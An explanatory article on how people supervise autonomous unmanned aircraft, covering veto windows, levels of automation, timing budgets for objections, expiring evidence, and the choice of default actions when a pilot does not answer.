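# Veto windows, timeouts and lost-link fallback in the supervision of unmanned aircraft

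## How a person supervises an aircraft that acts on its own

An unmanned aircraft has no pilot on board. A person elsewhere steers it by remote control, or a computer flies it while that person watches. Armed forces use them for surveillance and strikes, and civil operators use them for border patrol, firefighting, farming and weather observation.

Many unmanned aircraft have software that can plan a way around bad weather, avoid another aircraft or pick a place to land, and somebody has to decide how much of this needs a person's agreement. One arrangement is the veto window, in which the aircraft announces an action and the pilot has a limited time to stop it. If the pilot does not respond in time, the aircraft takes its default action, which is very often the one it announced. This keeps a busy pilot from delaying the aircraft, but a lack of response does not show whether the pilot agreed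 or was looking at another screen.

### The aircraft, the pilot station and the link

An unmanned aircraft system has three main parts. The aircraft carries a flight computer and sensors, the pilot station holds the screens and controls, and the command link (the C2 link in aviation rules) connects the two. The link carries instructions up to the aircraft and sends back its position, speed, fuel state and faults. At a workshop recorded in the National Academies' *The Reality of Full Ground-Control Automation* (2018), Rob Hughes of the manufacturer Northrop Grumman counted the operator, the links and the automation together as "command and control", and suggested that regulators might have to certify them as one system.

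Over short distances the link can be a direct radio signal, which needs a clear line between the two antennas. Hills can block that line, and at longer distances the curve of the Earth does. Beyond that range the signal needs a relay, which may be a mast, another aircraft or a satellite. Relays add delay. A geostationary satellite is roughly 36,000 kilometres up, so a signal takes about a quarter of a second to reach it and come back down. A command and the aircraft's reply therefore take about half a second, plus processing time. This means the pilot sees slightly old information, and each command reaches the aircraft shortly after the pilot sends it.

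The link can also fail outright, for example when the aircraft banks and its wing blocks the antenna, a transmitter breaks, another signal interferes, or an enemy jams the frequency. After a set period without a usable link, the aircraft starts its fallback, a behaviour its operators have programmed, such as holding, returning, landing or ending the flight.

Some decisions have to be made on board because of delay alone. Marcie Langelier of the US Navy told the same workshop that communication and processing can take too long when two aircraft are closing on each other fast, so collision avoidance on the Navy's Triton has to run automatically on the aircraft. The pilot learns of the manoeuvre as soon as possible afterwards.

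### In the loop, on the loop, out of the loop

Engineers call the pilot's job supervisory control. *Mitigation of Human Supervisory Control Wait Times through Automation Strategies* (Mitchell, Cummings and Sheridan, 2005) describes it as a cycle: the person plans a task, instructs the computer, monitors it, intervenes when the plan ends or something goes wrong, and learns from the result. Most of the time the person is monitoring. The National Research Council's *Supervisory Control Systems* (1983) described such jobs as combining very high responsibility with very little to do, which is awkward for anyone who must notice a message and object to it within seconds.

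Supervisors may not always have so little to do. Draper and van Breda, introducing the work of a NATO research group, describe the aim of having one supervisor control several highly automated vehicles, each able to make some decisions outside its original mission plan. The supervisor would then have to judge quickly whether each of these decisions was sensible.

People commonly describe the pilot's position in relation to a "loop", the cycle of observing, deciding and acting. A human in the loop has to do something before each action goes ahead. A human on the loop supervises and can intervene, but the machine does not need approval for each action. A human out of the loop has no effective chance to intervene. Saget, Legras and Coppin (2008), in *Cooperative Interface for a Swarm of UAVs*, give an example that fits all three, although they use it for a different purpose. An unmanned aircraft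 could land under full manual control, land automatically while the operator can disconnect the autopilot and take over, or land automatically with no possibility of intervention.

Human-factors researchers also use "out of the loop" for a person who has the controls but has lost track of what is happening. This second meaning causes some confusion. A pilot who is on the loop according to the design documents can still be out of the loop in this sense if they have a working veto button but don't realize there is anything to veto.

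### The ten-level scale and its sixth level

The best-known description of the range between manual and automatic control came from work on underwater robots. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, reviewed how people control remote vehicles and manipulators, and proposed ten levels of automation. Most later authors use the condensed form of the scale given below.

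| Level | What the computer does |
|---|---|
| 1 | Gives no help; the human decides and acts |
| 2 | Offers a full set of options |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few |
| 4 | Suggests one option |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the human approves |
| 6 | Gives the human a limited time to veto, then acts |
| 7 | Acts, then always informs the human |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the human only on request |
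| 9 | Acts, and informs the human only if it decides to |
| 10 | Decides and acts without regard to the human |

Level 6 is the veto window, and its wording has changed. *Beyond Cooperative Robotics* (Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues, 2011) gives both versions. In the 1978 table, the computer selects an action and "informs the human in plenty of time to stop it". In the condensed list, taken from a later article by Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, the computer allows the human "a restricted time to veto before automatic execution". The older wording requires that the human have ample time to intervene, while the newer one requires only that there be a limited time to do so. An aircraft that gives its pilot four seconds to read a map and object therefore meets the newer definition but not the older one. The newer wording has spread so widely that even Mitchell, Cummings and Sheridan attribute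 it to the 1978 report, which Sheridan co-wrote.

The 1978 table breaks each level down into functions such as requesting options, selecting an action, approving it, starting it and telling the human about it. Johnson and colleagues also noticed that the table has no function for stopping an action, although level 6 depends on one. They suspect that the omission comes from treating the work as a sequence of steps. To use a veto, a person has to follow and judge the machine's work while it is going on.

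Sheridan and Verplank's scale was also much narrower than its later reputation suggests. Its original title limited it to "a single elemental decisive step". An aircraft therefore has no single level. It may operate at level 10 when keeping its wings level, level 6 when changing its route and level 5 when releasing a payload. According to the later textbook *Modeling Human–System Interaction*, Sheridan and Verplank wanted to counter the belief that a system is either automated or not, and never intended the levels as guidance for designers.

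Critics have also objected to placing the levels on a single line from low to high. *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence* (2020) calls the single line "mind-limiting" and puts automation and human control on separate axes, so that a system can have a lot of both. Johnson and colleagues doubt that the levels are in order. Software that shows a pilot three routes and filters out a fourth sits at level 3, but if the pilot has no other way to learn of the fourth route, the software has already made much of the decision. The objections seem right, and they are a reason not to rank aircraft by level number, though level 6 is still a useful name for one specific arrangement.

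### PACT: action unless revoked

British researchers developed a similar arrangement for fast-jet pilots. *From Safety Net to Augmented Cognition*, a 2002 symposium paper by Taylor, Brown and Dickson, describes a Ministry of Defence project on computer assistance for overloaded pilots. The project's framework for pilot authorisation and control of tasks (PACT) has six levels, some of them named after army terms for fire and logistic support.

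| PACT level | What the computer does | What the pilot can do |
|---|---|---|
| 5, Automatic | Acts with full autonomy | Interrupt |
| 4, Direct Support | Takes the advised action unless the pilot revokes it | Revoke the action |
| 3, In Support | Advises, and acts if the pilot authorises it | Accept the advice and authorise the action |
| 2, Advisory | Advises | Accept the advice |
| 1, At Call | Advises only on request | Everything |
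| 0, Commanded | Nothing | Everything |

The wording of PACT level 4 is "Advised action unless revoked". The computer must advise the pilot before it acts, but the table doesn't specify how long the pilot has to revoke the action, or whether revoking means preventing it or calling it off once it has begun. The level is similar to Sheridan and Verplank's level 6, but a designer who treated the two as identical would have to add a time limit to PACT level 4.

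PACT adds an account of where the computer's permission comes from. The pilot makes "contracts" with the automation, usually before the flight, which set a normal level for each task and the conditions under which that level may change. In one display, the normal level for releasing chaff (strips that confuse enemy radar) is Automatic, and the contract lets it drop to level 4, 2 or 0 in certain circumstances, such as when less than 30% of the chaff remains. This is prior authorisation, in which a human decides before the event to permit defined actions within defined limits.

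Contracts can also raise the level of automation. If a pilot is badly disoriented and cannot recover, the proposed design moves flight-control recovery up to Direct Support, so that the aircraft rights itself unless the pilot revokes the action. The pilot therefore holds the veto when least able to use it. Taylor and colleagues accept this because the alternative is a crash, and they write of the pilot's "implicit or explicit" consent. They developed this part on a storyboard and did not report a flight trial of it. Their pilot was also aboard the aircraft, so revoking an action did not depend on a radio link. They describe the pilot of an unmanned aircraft as already, to some degree, out of the loop.

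### One storm, two ways of asking

Under management by consent, the machine proposes an action and takes it only after the human approves, while under management by exception it goes ahead unless the human objects. Mitchell and colleagues place these at levels 5 and 6 of the ten-level scale. PACT's In Support and Direct Support levels, as worded, describe the same two arrangements.

An aircraft flying at 100 knots towards a storm 20 kilometres ahead will reach it in about six and a half minutes. Its software finds a detour to the south that stays clear of the storm if the turn begins within three minutes. Under management by consent, the new route appears on the pilot's screen with a button to accept it, and the aircraft turns only if the pilot accepts. If the pilot is on the telephone and doesn't respond in time, the aircraft keeps to its old route and the detour will no longer avoid the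 storm.

Under management by exception, the pilot sees the same route with a countdown of, say, 60 seconds. A pilot who knows that a crop-spraying aircraft is working to the south can reject the route before the countdown ends. If the pilot is on the telephone and does not respond in time, the aircraft turns onto the route.

Both modes produce the same flight when the pilot answers in time. If no answer comes, an aircraft under management by consent may continue into a storm, while one under management by exception may turn towards traffic that its software had no data on. Experiments comparing the two modes have given mixed results. Designers also use management by exception for actions more serious than a detour. Cummings and Mitchell's *Operator Scheduling Strategies in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs* describes a simulator in which one person supervised four armed aircraft. In its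 most automated setting, a box appeared up to 30 seconds before each aircraft armed or fired a weapon, and the person could use it to veto the action.

### Who may stop it, what happens otherwise, and who allowed it

Discussions of such systems often confuse three separate questions. The first is who may stop an action. In the storm example it is the pilot, though a design could give the same power to a commander or to nobody. The second is what happens if nobody stops it, which is the default action. Two aircraft with identical veto buttons can have different default actions, so that when the countdown ends one turns south while the other circles where it is. The third is who permitted the aircraft to carry out the default action without a further human decision. That permission is its default-action authority, and it may come from the pilot before take-off, from the operating company or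 from a commander.

Saget and colleagues distinguish the authority that a person or machine has within an operating mode from the authority to choose the mode. A person who selects the fully automatic landing has permitted a landing that nobody can stop. If software instead switches itself into the mode with a veto, the pilot can stop the landing but may never have agreed to be asked in that way. "Human on the loop" refers only to the power to stop, so a manufacturer can truthfully promise that a human is always on the loop without specifying who chooses the mode or what the pilot has agreed to.

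The ten-level scale also leaves open where an aircraft's permission to act comes from. Johnson and colleagues point out that the scale assumes a human who starts the activity and has a duty to monitor it. A person who has just asked for a proposal has already given some permission. If the aircraft makes a proposal unprompted, hours into a flight and possibly to a pilot who took over from someone else, its permission has to come from another source.

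With many machines, a designer could avoid the problem by making the default action a stop. Mitchell and colleagues note that waiting for a human may not be critical for a ground robot clearing mines but can be extremely hazardous for an unmanned aircraft. An aeroplane must keep moving to stay up, and at 100 knots it travels about one and a half kilometres during a 30-second veto window. A multirotor can hover, but hovering uses up its battery. Cummings and Mitchell describe the control of an unmanned aircraft as nested loops, with basic flight control innermost, navigation around it and the mission outermost. If an inner loop fails, the outer ones fail too, so flight control has to keep running while a question about the route or the mission is unanswered.

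An aircraft that does nothing new keeps flying into whatever lies ahead. Mitchell and colleagues cite a Predator, a large American military unmanned aircraft, that had an accident in Bosnia in 1999 after it ran into icing. They say the extra workload delayed the crew's response beyond the critical point, and that automatic flight control would have prevented the accident. That is a confident conclusion about a single accident, but the mechanism they describe is general. The crew had full authority over the aircraft, and ice kept building while they worked out what to do.

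## The veto window and how long it has to be

According to Mitchell and colleagues, the Predator crew over Bosnia had all the authority they needed but used it too late. A veto window sets in advance the deadline for using that authority. It opens when the pilot's screen shows a particular action the aircraft is about to take, and it closes at the last moment the pilot can still prevent that action.

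### From proposal to execution

Many hobby pilots will have met a veto window as a low-battery warning. DJI (2025), a Chinese drone manufacturer, describes one in the manual for its Matrice 4 Series. When the battery has only enough charge left to fly home, the pilot's app shows a warning and starts a countdown. The aircraft flies home if the pilot confirms or does nothing, and carries on if the pilot cancels.

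| State | What happens in general | On the Matrice 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Proposal | Software selects an action | The charge falls to what the flight home needs |
| Notice | The pilot station displays the action | A warning appears in the app |
| Countdown | The pilot can still prevent the action | The app counts down |
| Veto | The pilot stops the action before it starts | The pilot cancels and flies on |
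| Extension | The pilot gets more time | The prompt offers only confirm and cancel |
| Early approval | The pilot agrees and the action starts at once | The pilot confirms |
| Execution | The aircraft carries out the action | The aircraft brakes, hovers, then flies home |
| Abort | The pilot breaks off an action that has started | The pilot presses the return or pause button |

The proposal and the notice are separate states because a message has to cross the command link between them. Software on the aircraft can select an action and start the veto countdown before the pilot's screen shows the proposal.

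A veto also keeps the aircraft where it was. If the pilot lets the return start and aborts it two minutes later, the aircraft will be somewhere else and have less charge. The Matrice pilot can abort the return only while the control signal is good.

A pilot who cancels the return may later face a landing that cannot be cancelled. In a note for developers who write apps for its drones, DJI warns that no further prompt follows a cancellation. If the pilot keeps flying until the battery has only enough charge to descend, the aircraft lands wherever it is. The pilot can still steer it sideways and change how fast it descends.

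DJI has used this arrangement for about a decade. According to its manual (DJI, 2016), the Mavic Pro system offered the choices "Go-home" and "Cancel", sounded an alarm on the remote controller and sent the aircraft home after ten seconds without an answer. A DJI staff member gave the same ten seconds for the Phantom series in a reply to a customer on the company's forum (DJI Stephen, 2020).

### Expiring approvals, abort buttons and taking over

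Three other arrangements look much like a veto window on the operator's screen. One is management by consent with a time limit, in which the aircraft drops its proposal if the operator doesn't approve it before the countdown ends.

The U.S. Department of Defense's *Unmanned System Safety Engineering Precepts Guide for DoD Acquisition* (2021) uses the term "deterministic checkpoint" for both approval requests and vetoes. At a checkpoint, a reviewer, which may be another piece of software, examines the behaviour that the software has planned. The reviewer decides whether to intercede if the software is supervised autonomous, or whether to approve the behaviour if it is semi-autonomous. Knowing that a system has checkpoints therefore doesn't establish that a person can veto anything, or that the reviewer has a set time to do so.

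Unlike a veto, an abort button comes with no prompt, so the pilot has to notice the problem unaided, usually after the action has begun. The guide recommends that operators be able to abort a mission where this is "appropriate and feasible", and adds a design rule that the abort function should bring the system to a safe state. This rule matters because stopping an aircraft halfway through a manoeuvre can be worse than letting it finish.

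The guide lists the ability to take control as a separate precept. A pilot who takes control needs to know where the aircraft is and what it is doing, and has to fly it or give it new instructions. Vetoing takes much less work, because the pilot only has to judge one proposal and press one button. This is the main advantage of a veto window when one person supervises several aircraft, but it works only if the pilot has time to judge the proposal.

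### The timing budget

People who supervise autonomous small drones need both time to intervene and a mechanism for doing it, according to *Explaining Autonomous Decisions in Swarms of Human-on-the-Loop Small Unmanned Aerial Systems* (2021), so a veto button alone is not enough. *Regulating human control over autonomous systems* (2020) illustrates the same problem with a hypothetical weapon whose operator has very little time to veto an attack, and discusses the conditions under which she is actually able to do so. A designer can answer the timing part of that question by comparing the time available with the time needed to veto.

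The time available is what remains after several subtractions:

time available = deadline − detection time − link delay down − link delay up − manoeuvre time

The deadline is the time, measured from when the hazard arose, by which the aircraft must have completed its manoeuvre to avoid harm. Detection time covers noticing the hazard and working out a proposal. The link delay is subtracted twice, because the notice must reach the pilot and the veto must reach the aircraft. The manoeuvre time is also subtracted, because an aircraft that needs eight seconds to turn away must start turning eight seconds before the deadline.

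The pilot needs enough time to notice the message, understand it, decide and press the button. This time varies between pilots and between occasions, so an average is of little use. The U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission's method for analysing operators' errors deals with the same problem by using the probability that an operator needs more time than is available. A designer of veto windows could do the same by choosing a share, say 95%, and calling the window adequate only if at least that share of pilots who want to object can do so before it closes.

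The deadline is often an estimate. DJI warns in its manual that if the aircraft has to change altitude a lot on its way home, differences in wind make it impossible to calculate battery use accurately. A countdown set to end exactly when the charge is expected to run short could therefore end too late, so a careful designer would subtract a margin.

### A worked example

A hypothetical aircraft detects a hazard and has 30 seconds to finish avoiding it. The manoeuvre takes 8 seconds and the link delay is 1 second each way, which leaves the pilot 20 seconds.

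The notice reaches the screen 1 second after detection. A veto sent at 21 seconds arrives at 22 seconds, just as the manoeuvre has to start, so the countdown on the screen should end at 21 seconds. If it ran to 22 seconds, a pilot who pressed the button with half a second left would be too late.

Suppose the pilots' response times follow a lognormal distribution, which means that the logarithms of the times form a bell curve. Most responses then fall fairly close together and a few take very long. Let the median be 10 seconds and the spread of the logarithms (sigma) 0.6. The share of intended vetoes that arrive in time is

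Φ(ln(20/10) / 0.6) = Φ(1.16) ≈ 88%

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Although the pilot has twice the median response time, about one intended veto in eight comes too late. To raise the share to 95% the window would have to last about 27 seconds, and for 99% about 40 seconds, which is more than the whole 30 seconds before the deadline.

| Change to the example | Intended vetoes that arrive in time |
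|---|---|
| None | 88% |
| Link delay of 3 seconds each way | 78% |
| Median response of 15 seconds | 68% |
| Window of 10 seconds | 50% |
| Sigma of 0.28 | 99% |

The last row uses a figure from nuclear control rooms. *InSight-R* (2025), which looks for risky paths through operating procedures, follows guidance that models operators' task times as lognormal with sigma fixed at 0.28. Control-room staff carry out rehearsed procedures in a room built for the purpose, so response times will probably vary more for a drone pilot who looks up from another task to find an unfamiliar map. How much more needs to be measured, because the difference changes the result by over ten percentage points even when the median stays the same.

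The shape of the response-time distribution is also uncertain. *Human Trust-based Feedback Control* (2020) notes that researchers have commonly used lognormal distributions but that an "ex-Gaussian" distribution, which combines a bell curve with an exponential tail, fits better. Two distributions can be nearly the same for typical responses but differ for slow ones, which determine how many vetoes miss the window. Pilots' response times to real collision warnings are better evidence than any assumed curve, but they come from a different task.

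The 88% applies only to pilots who want to object, so it leaves out those who read a bad proposal and see nothing wrong with it.

A veto at the last moment also leaves only 8 seconds until the deadline, with no manoeuvre under way. This does no harm if the pilot knows that the hazard is a false alarm. If the hazard is real and the pilot objects only to the proposed manoeuvre, the pilot has only those 8 seconds to choose another, send it and have the aircraft fly it. Where such objections are likely, the designer should shorten the window further to leave time for the pilot's alternative.

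### Several windows at once

Suppose that one pilot supervises aircraft A and B, and both announce a manoeuvre at the same moment with 20 seconds to object. The pilot deals with A and then turns to B. Although each screen shows a full 20-second countdown, a veto for B arrives in time only if the two response times add up to 20 seconds or less. If the response times are independent and follow the distribution above, the chance of a timely veto is about 43% for B and below 10% for a third aircraft in the queue.

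When the deadlines differ, the order in which the pilot takes the requests matters a lot. If B allows 30 seconds instead of 20, a pilot who starts with A will get 88% of intended vetoes to A in time and about 77% to B, compared with 43% and 97% for a pilot who starts with B. Sorting the queue by deadline is therefore a sensible starting rule. It works badly when the proposal with the earliest deadline is harmless, such as a small change of altitude, and a later one would send an aircraft over a crowd. A better queue would also consider how much damage each default action could do if it were mistaken.

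Current American rules for small civil drones mostly avoid the problem. According to *GURU* (2026), one person may not act as remote pilot for more than one aircraft at a time without a waiver. *GURU* treats this limit as a reflection of the attention direct control demands, and argues that one person giving inputs one after another cannot keep up with a whole team's routes, collisions, objectives and broken radio links. It cites a programme of DARPA, the US defence research agency, that considered teams of up to 250 air and ground robots.

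A veto window reduces the work per aircraft, but one pilot can probably still handle only a limited number of aircraft. The mean response time in the example is about 12 seconds, a little above the median because some responses are much slower. If each aircraft opens a window at random, on average every ten minutes, a pilot with 10 aircraft spends about a fifth of the time on requests, and about one request in five arrives while the pilot is dealing with another. With 25 aircraft, half of the requests arrive while the pilot is busy. With 50, the pilot has practically no time for anything else and a backlog builds up. These figures are probably optimistic, because real requests would often cluster, as when a single storm affects several aircraft at once.

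Several triggers can also occur at once on one aircraft. The PX4 guide *Safety (Failsafe) Configuration* explains that this widely used open-source autopilot then takes the more severe action. If one failure calls for a return and another for a landing, the aircraft lands. The pilot therefore doesn't face two competing countdowns. However, a pilot who has just decided that a return is acceptable may not realize that the pending action is now a landing, so a change of action should produce a new notice.

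### When the evidence expires before the pilot decides

The budget so far assumes that the proposal stays good while the pilot considers it. *Guarded Swarms in the Loop* (Borghoff, Bottoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulation in which this assumption can fail. Two quadrotors and a ground vehicle guard a stretch of coast 400 metres square, and a small drone flies in from the sea at 6 metres per second. Radar and radio sensors must both indicate a target, and a camera must then confirm it. If a human supervisor approves the mission, one quadrotor intercepts the intruder while the ground vehicle observes.

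Each confirmation of the threat is valid for ten seconds. The fixed camera has the intruder in view for about 8.5 seconds and renews the confirmation during that time, so the threat remains valid for about 18.5 seconds after the first confirmation. Borghoff and colleagues delayed the approval by 0, 5, 10 or 20 seconds, with 20 runs for each delay.

| Delay before approval | Runs in which the mission went ahead |
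|---|---|
| 0 seconds | 20 of 20 |
| 5 seconds | 20 of 20 |
| 10 seconds | 20 of 20 |
| 20 seconds | 0 of 20 |

The experiment included no delays between 10 and 20 seconds, so the limit of about 18.5 seconds is based on how long the threat stayed valid, not on missions failing at that point. All the runs used the same scenario, with a script in place of the supervisor. The experiment therefore shows how long a person would have had, but not how long a person would take.

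Borghoff and colleagues conclude that the lifetime of the evidence limits the time for human deliberation, and that designers should base it on the expected decision time as well as how often the sensors report. The intruder travels 60 metres in ten seconds, so a longer lifetime also means that the supervisor approves a response to a more outdated position. The simulation somewhat understates the age of the evidence, because a confirmed threat gets its full ten seconds even when the camera observation behind it is already up to about two seconds old.

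This was a test of an approval that expires. When the supervisor took too long, the evidence lapsed and the swarm did nothing. With a veto window, the same delay would let the action go ahead. If the aircraft opens a 20-second window on evidence that is valid for 18.5 seconds and no veto comes, it will act on a threat that is no longer valid under its own rules, unless it checks the evidence again first. That check is easy to leave out because in a system that waits for approval, the expiry alone prevents the action.

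The age of the evidence and the length of the decision are also measured from different starting points. *Mission-Aware Attestation Envelopes for Time-Critical Autonomous Action* (2026), a study of road vehicles, treats them as separate ways for an authorisation to fail. The evidence (in that study, evidence that a system is intact) may be too old by the time of the decision, or the decision may take longer than the physical situation allows. If an aircraft's sensor data expires after 15 seconds and is already 6 seconds old when the notice appears, the pilot has 9 seconds, even if the aircraft could physically wait for 20.

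### What the notice shows and whether the clock can stop

Before choosing a window's length, designers have to find out where people will want to step in. Agrawal, Cleland-Huang and Steghöfer (2020), in *Model-Driven Requirements for Humans-on-the-Loop Multi-UAV Missions*, developed a method for this while working with firefighters on a drone system for river rescues. In their model, a person can intervene by giving the drones information, issuing a command or changing a drone's permissions. A command deals with the present case, but withdrawing permission to return home on a low battery prevents every such return until somebody restores the permission.

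One of their cases shows that an override may need more than a veto. A drone following a person in the water runs low on battery and requests a replacement from the other drones. By default, they select one among themselves. In the modelled override, the operator assigns a particular drone to take over the tracking and also suspends the search for a replacement. Without the suspension, the drones could go on to pick another one.

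Agrawal and colleagues supply 17 questions for designers to ask the people who will use the system. The questions cover what triggers a command, what information it should contain, how the drone should respond and when a person might override a decision after hearing the reasons for it. The list should also cover how many seconds the person has and what the drone does in the meantime, but it has no question on either. The method is also at an early stage, since its developers had applied the questions to notes from earlier brainstorming sessions but had not yet built the resulting interactions into their system.

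They recommend that a drone explain a decision when asked, giving the information it had, the decision itself and a reason that a person can understand. With the link in the worked example, asking for reasons and getting an answer would take 2 of the 20 seconds, so the main reason should come with the notice. But each extra line takes time to read. For a low battery, DJI makes a compact set of figures available to app developers, including the flight time left, the time needed to get home or to land, the charge that each would use and the seconds left on the countdown. A pilot would also want to see the consequence of a veto, which in this case may be a landing somewhere inconvenient.

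Saget and colleagues propose reducing the interface's demands on the operator as the mission gets busier. Their planned software would estimate workload from recent commands and alarms, then decide whether to send a message and how to word it. This makes sense for routine information but is risky for veto notices. Withholding a notice from a busy operator removes the veto when the operator is least likely to spot the action some other way. Shorter wording or an audible alarm would reduce the load while preserving the chance to veto.

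Pausing the countdown gives a pilot more time to decide but does not delay the hazard, so an extension is safe only if the aircraft can do something that moves the deadline back. By default, PX4 does this for most failures by first making the aircraft hover or circle for a set number of seconds, so that the user can notice what is happening and override the planned response. Nobody has approved this hold, and it uses battery, but it is usually a mild action. Users can set the delay to zero, which removes the window but keeps the failure response. Extensions also need a limit based on the aircraft's remaining charge, or a pilot who keeps asking for more time will eventually have no good options left.

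### How the pilot knows that a veto has worked

A pilot may try to veto the planned response with an input that does not cancel it. According to the PX4 documentation, moving the control sticks during the hold does not override the response, and the user normally has to switch the flight mode. A startled pilot may well grab the sticks first, so the notice should state which input works, and training should include it.

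The veto also has to act at a point that the software proposing an action cannot bypass. Borghoff and colleagues tested this with an automatic safety monitor that vetoed commands when a drone came too close to an obstacle. They tampered with the program that steered the drone so that it sent the drone towards a building. When that program was also responsible for applying the veto, the drone hit the building in all ten runs, at nearly 5 metres per second. When a separate gate between the program and the autopilot blocked the vetoed commands, the drone stopped about 6 metres short in all ten runs. The vetoes in this test came from software, but a pilot's veto would have the same weakness if only the program that proposed an action could cancel it.

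In their simulation, one approval could also release the same mission many times, each with a new identifier. An early version of the software treated every copy as a new task, so it sent both quadrotors after one intruder and they collided. A veto tied to a message's identifier would fail in a similar way, because the software could issue the same proposal a second later under a new identifier. The veto has to apply to the action, and the designer has to decide how long it lasts. At the other extreme, a single cancellation silences DJI's low-battery prompt permanently.

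Clocks are another weak point. When Borghoff and colleagues held the safety monitor's clock at zero, it treated all its sensor data as unusable and grounded a healthy aircraft. When they froze the clock at a plausible time, the monitor failed to detect that its sensors had stopped reporting. They recommend an independent timer that an attacker cannot alter. On an aircraft with a veto window, a frozen clock could keep the countdown from ending, and a fast one could end it while the pilot's screen still showed time remaining.

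A button that changes colour shows only that the pilot station registered the press. The pilot also needs a reply from the aircraft, and possibly a check that the reply is true. *Integrating Counter-UAS Systems into the UTM System for Reliable Decision Making* (2021) sets out what an authority should do when a drone has exceeded its permitted flight time. If the operator does not answer, the authority orders a stop and allows a counter-drone system to act after a time-out. If the operator disputes the claim or reports being unable to stop, the authority assesses the risk before deciding. If the operator reports having stopped, the authority uses the counter-drone system to check. A veto interface could similarly distinguish no reply from a reply that the aircraft cannot comply, and compare the aircraft's reply with its movement.

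The acknowledgement also takes time to arrive. In the worked example, a pilot who presses the veto button at the last useful moment, 21 seconds after detection, cannot receive an acknowledgement before 23 seconds. If none has arrived by then and the pilot immediately sends an abort, the abort reaches the aircraft at 24 seconds, 2 seconds after an unvetoed manoeuvre begins.

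## What the aircraft should do when nobody answers

Somebody has to choose the default action in advance, without knowing exactly what the aircraft will run into. There are five main kinds.

| Default action | Example | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Carry out the proposal | Fly home on a low battery | The proposal may be wrong |
| Keep the present course | Continue a search | The problem behind the proposal remains |
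| Hold | Hover or circle | Holding uses up fuel or charge |
| Take a smaller, reversible step | Follow a possible victim until someone confirms the sighting | Another task has to wait |
| Ask someone else | Send the request to a second pilot | The second pilot may not answer either |

The river-rescue drones that Agrawal and colleagues modelled can take a smaller step first. When a drone's vision software detects a person in the water with enough confidence, the drone starts following that person and requests confirmation from the commander. If the commander replies a minute later that the object is a log, the drone goes back to searching and has lost only a minute. On a lower autonomy setting, the drone requests confirmation before it starts following, and the current may carry the person out of view while the commander is busy.

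The same problem can call for opposite defaults on different missions. When the battery is low, these drones normally warn the operator and eventually fly home. Discussions with the US Navy led to a different design for man-overboard searches. If a drone has found somebody and no other drone or rescue unit is nearby, its automatic return switches off, because losing a drone is much better than losing track of a person. Unless a human switches the return back on, the drone stays until its battery runs out, then lands on the water and serves as a beacon.

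If the operator doesn't answer, the aircraft can ask a second person, but it still needs a default action in case that person doesn't answer either. The second person also needs time to understand the situation. The U.S. Department of Defense recommends in its safety guide that during a transfer of control, the first operator keep control until the second has confirmed receiving all the data needed to operate the aircraft. An aircraft that needs an answer within 20 seconds has no time for such a transfer, so the second person should be able to veto its proposed action without taking control.

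### Doing nothing is also an action

The pilot's options shrink while the aircraft waits, so a default of "do nothing" leaves less of the decision to the pilot than it seems to.

Battery charge is the simplest example. Suppose a drone is 10 minutes from home and has 15 minutes of charge. If hovering and cruising use power at the same rate, the drone can hover for 5 minutes before it has to turn back. If it keeps flying outward, it has only two and a half minutes, because each minute out also adds a minute to the flight home. After that, the drone cannot get home even if the pilot answers and orders it back.

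Other aircraft cause a similar problem. The Department of Defense guide describes an unmanned aircraft that is flying a fixed pattern when another aircraft appears in the area. The operator has to abort the pattern and send the unmanned aircraft to a different waypoint. If the operator doesn't respond, continuing the pattern is the dangerous choice. Likewise, the aircraft in the earlier storm example will fly into the storm if it waits more than three minutes for permission.

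A default labelled safe can still turn out badly. In one of the guide's examples, an unmanned boat's steering cable snapped and the boat went into its preset safe state, which left it spinning until it ran out of fuel. The guide defines a safe state as one with an acceptable level of risk for the current operating mode and environment, so the same behaviour can be safe at one point in a mission and unsafe later. Hovering in calm air with a full battery is a good default, but it becomes a poor one ten minutes later when the battery is nearly empty. The default action must therefore depend on the aircraft's condition when the countdown ends.

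### How sure the aircraft has to be

If every option has a drawback, the designer needs a way to compare them. In the simplest case, the aircraft can either carry out a proposal or drop it. Let p be the probability that the proposal is right, C_wrong the loss from carrying out a wrong proposal, and C_omit the loss from dropping a right one.

Carrying out the proposal does harm only if it is wrong, so the expected cost is (1 − p) × C_wrong. Dropping it does harm only if it is right, so the expected cost is p × C_omit. Carrying it out is better when

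p > C_wrong / (C_wrong + C_omit)

If an aircraft detours around a storm that isn't there, it wastes some fuel, a harm we can score as 1. If it flies into a real storm, it might be destroyed, which we can score as 20. The aircraft should therefore turn whenever the chance that the storm warning is correct exceeds 1/21, or about 5%, even if the warning is probably false.

For a military strike, unlike a reroute, acting wrongly is worse than failing to act. Suppose attacking the wrong target does 100 units of harm and missing a real one does 5. The threshold is then 100/105, or about 95%. These numbers are only illustrative, but they show why one default cannot suit every action. Software that is right 90% of the time is easily good enough to reroute an aircraft by default, but not to fire a weapon.

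### What a pilot's silence is worth as evidence

If a silent pilot has looked at the proposal and found nothing wrong with it, the silence is evidence that the proposal is right. Its strength depends on how often the pilot objects to wrong proposals compared with right ones.

Suppose the software makes 1,000 proposals, 90% of them right, and an attentive pilot vetoes 80% of the wrong ones and 5% of the right ones.

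| | Right proposals | Wrong proposals |
|---|---|---|
| Software proposes | 900 | 100 |
| Pilot vetoes | 45 | 80 |
| Pilot stays silent | 855 | 20 |

The pilot stays silent 875 times, and in 855 of those cases the proposal is right. Silence from this pilot therefore raises the probability that a proposal is right from 90% to about 98%. If the pilot is unreachable, all 1,000 proposals go unanswered and the probability stays at 90%.

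The strike, with its threshold of about 95%, passes in the first case and fails in the second, even though nothing about the target has changed and the aircraft received no answer either time. The storm reroute passes in both cases because 90% is already far above its threshold of 5%.

With these figures, silence changes the decision only when a wrong action is between 9 and about 43 times as harmful as leaving a needed action undone. Below that range, the aircraft should act whether or not anyone is watching. The aircraft should wait for explicit approval above that range, because even an attentive pilot's silence is not enough to justify acting.

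A timeout should therefore count as evidence only when the system has verified that the pilot was reachable. At a minimum, the command link must work throughout the window and the pilot station must confirm that it displayed the notice. The Department of Defense guide recommends that unmanned systems be able to distinguish a planned loss of communications from an unexpected one. This distinction helps because a pilot who expected the gap may have given instructions for it, while silence during an unexpected gap carries no information about the proposal.

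If the system cannot confirm that the pilot was reachable, it should fall back on the original 90%. It can still reroute around the storm, but it should not carry out the strike.

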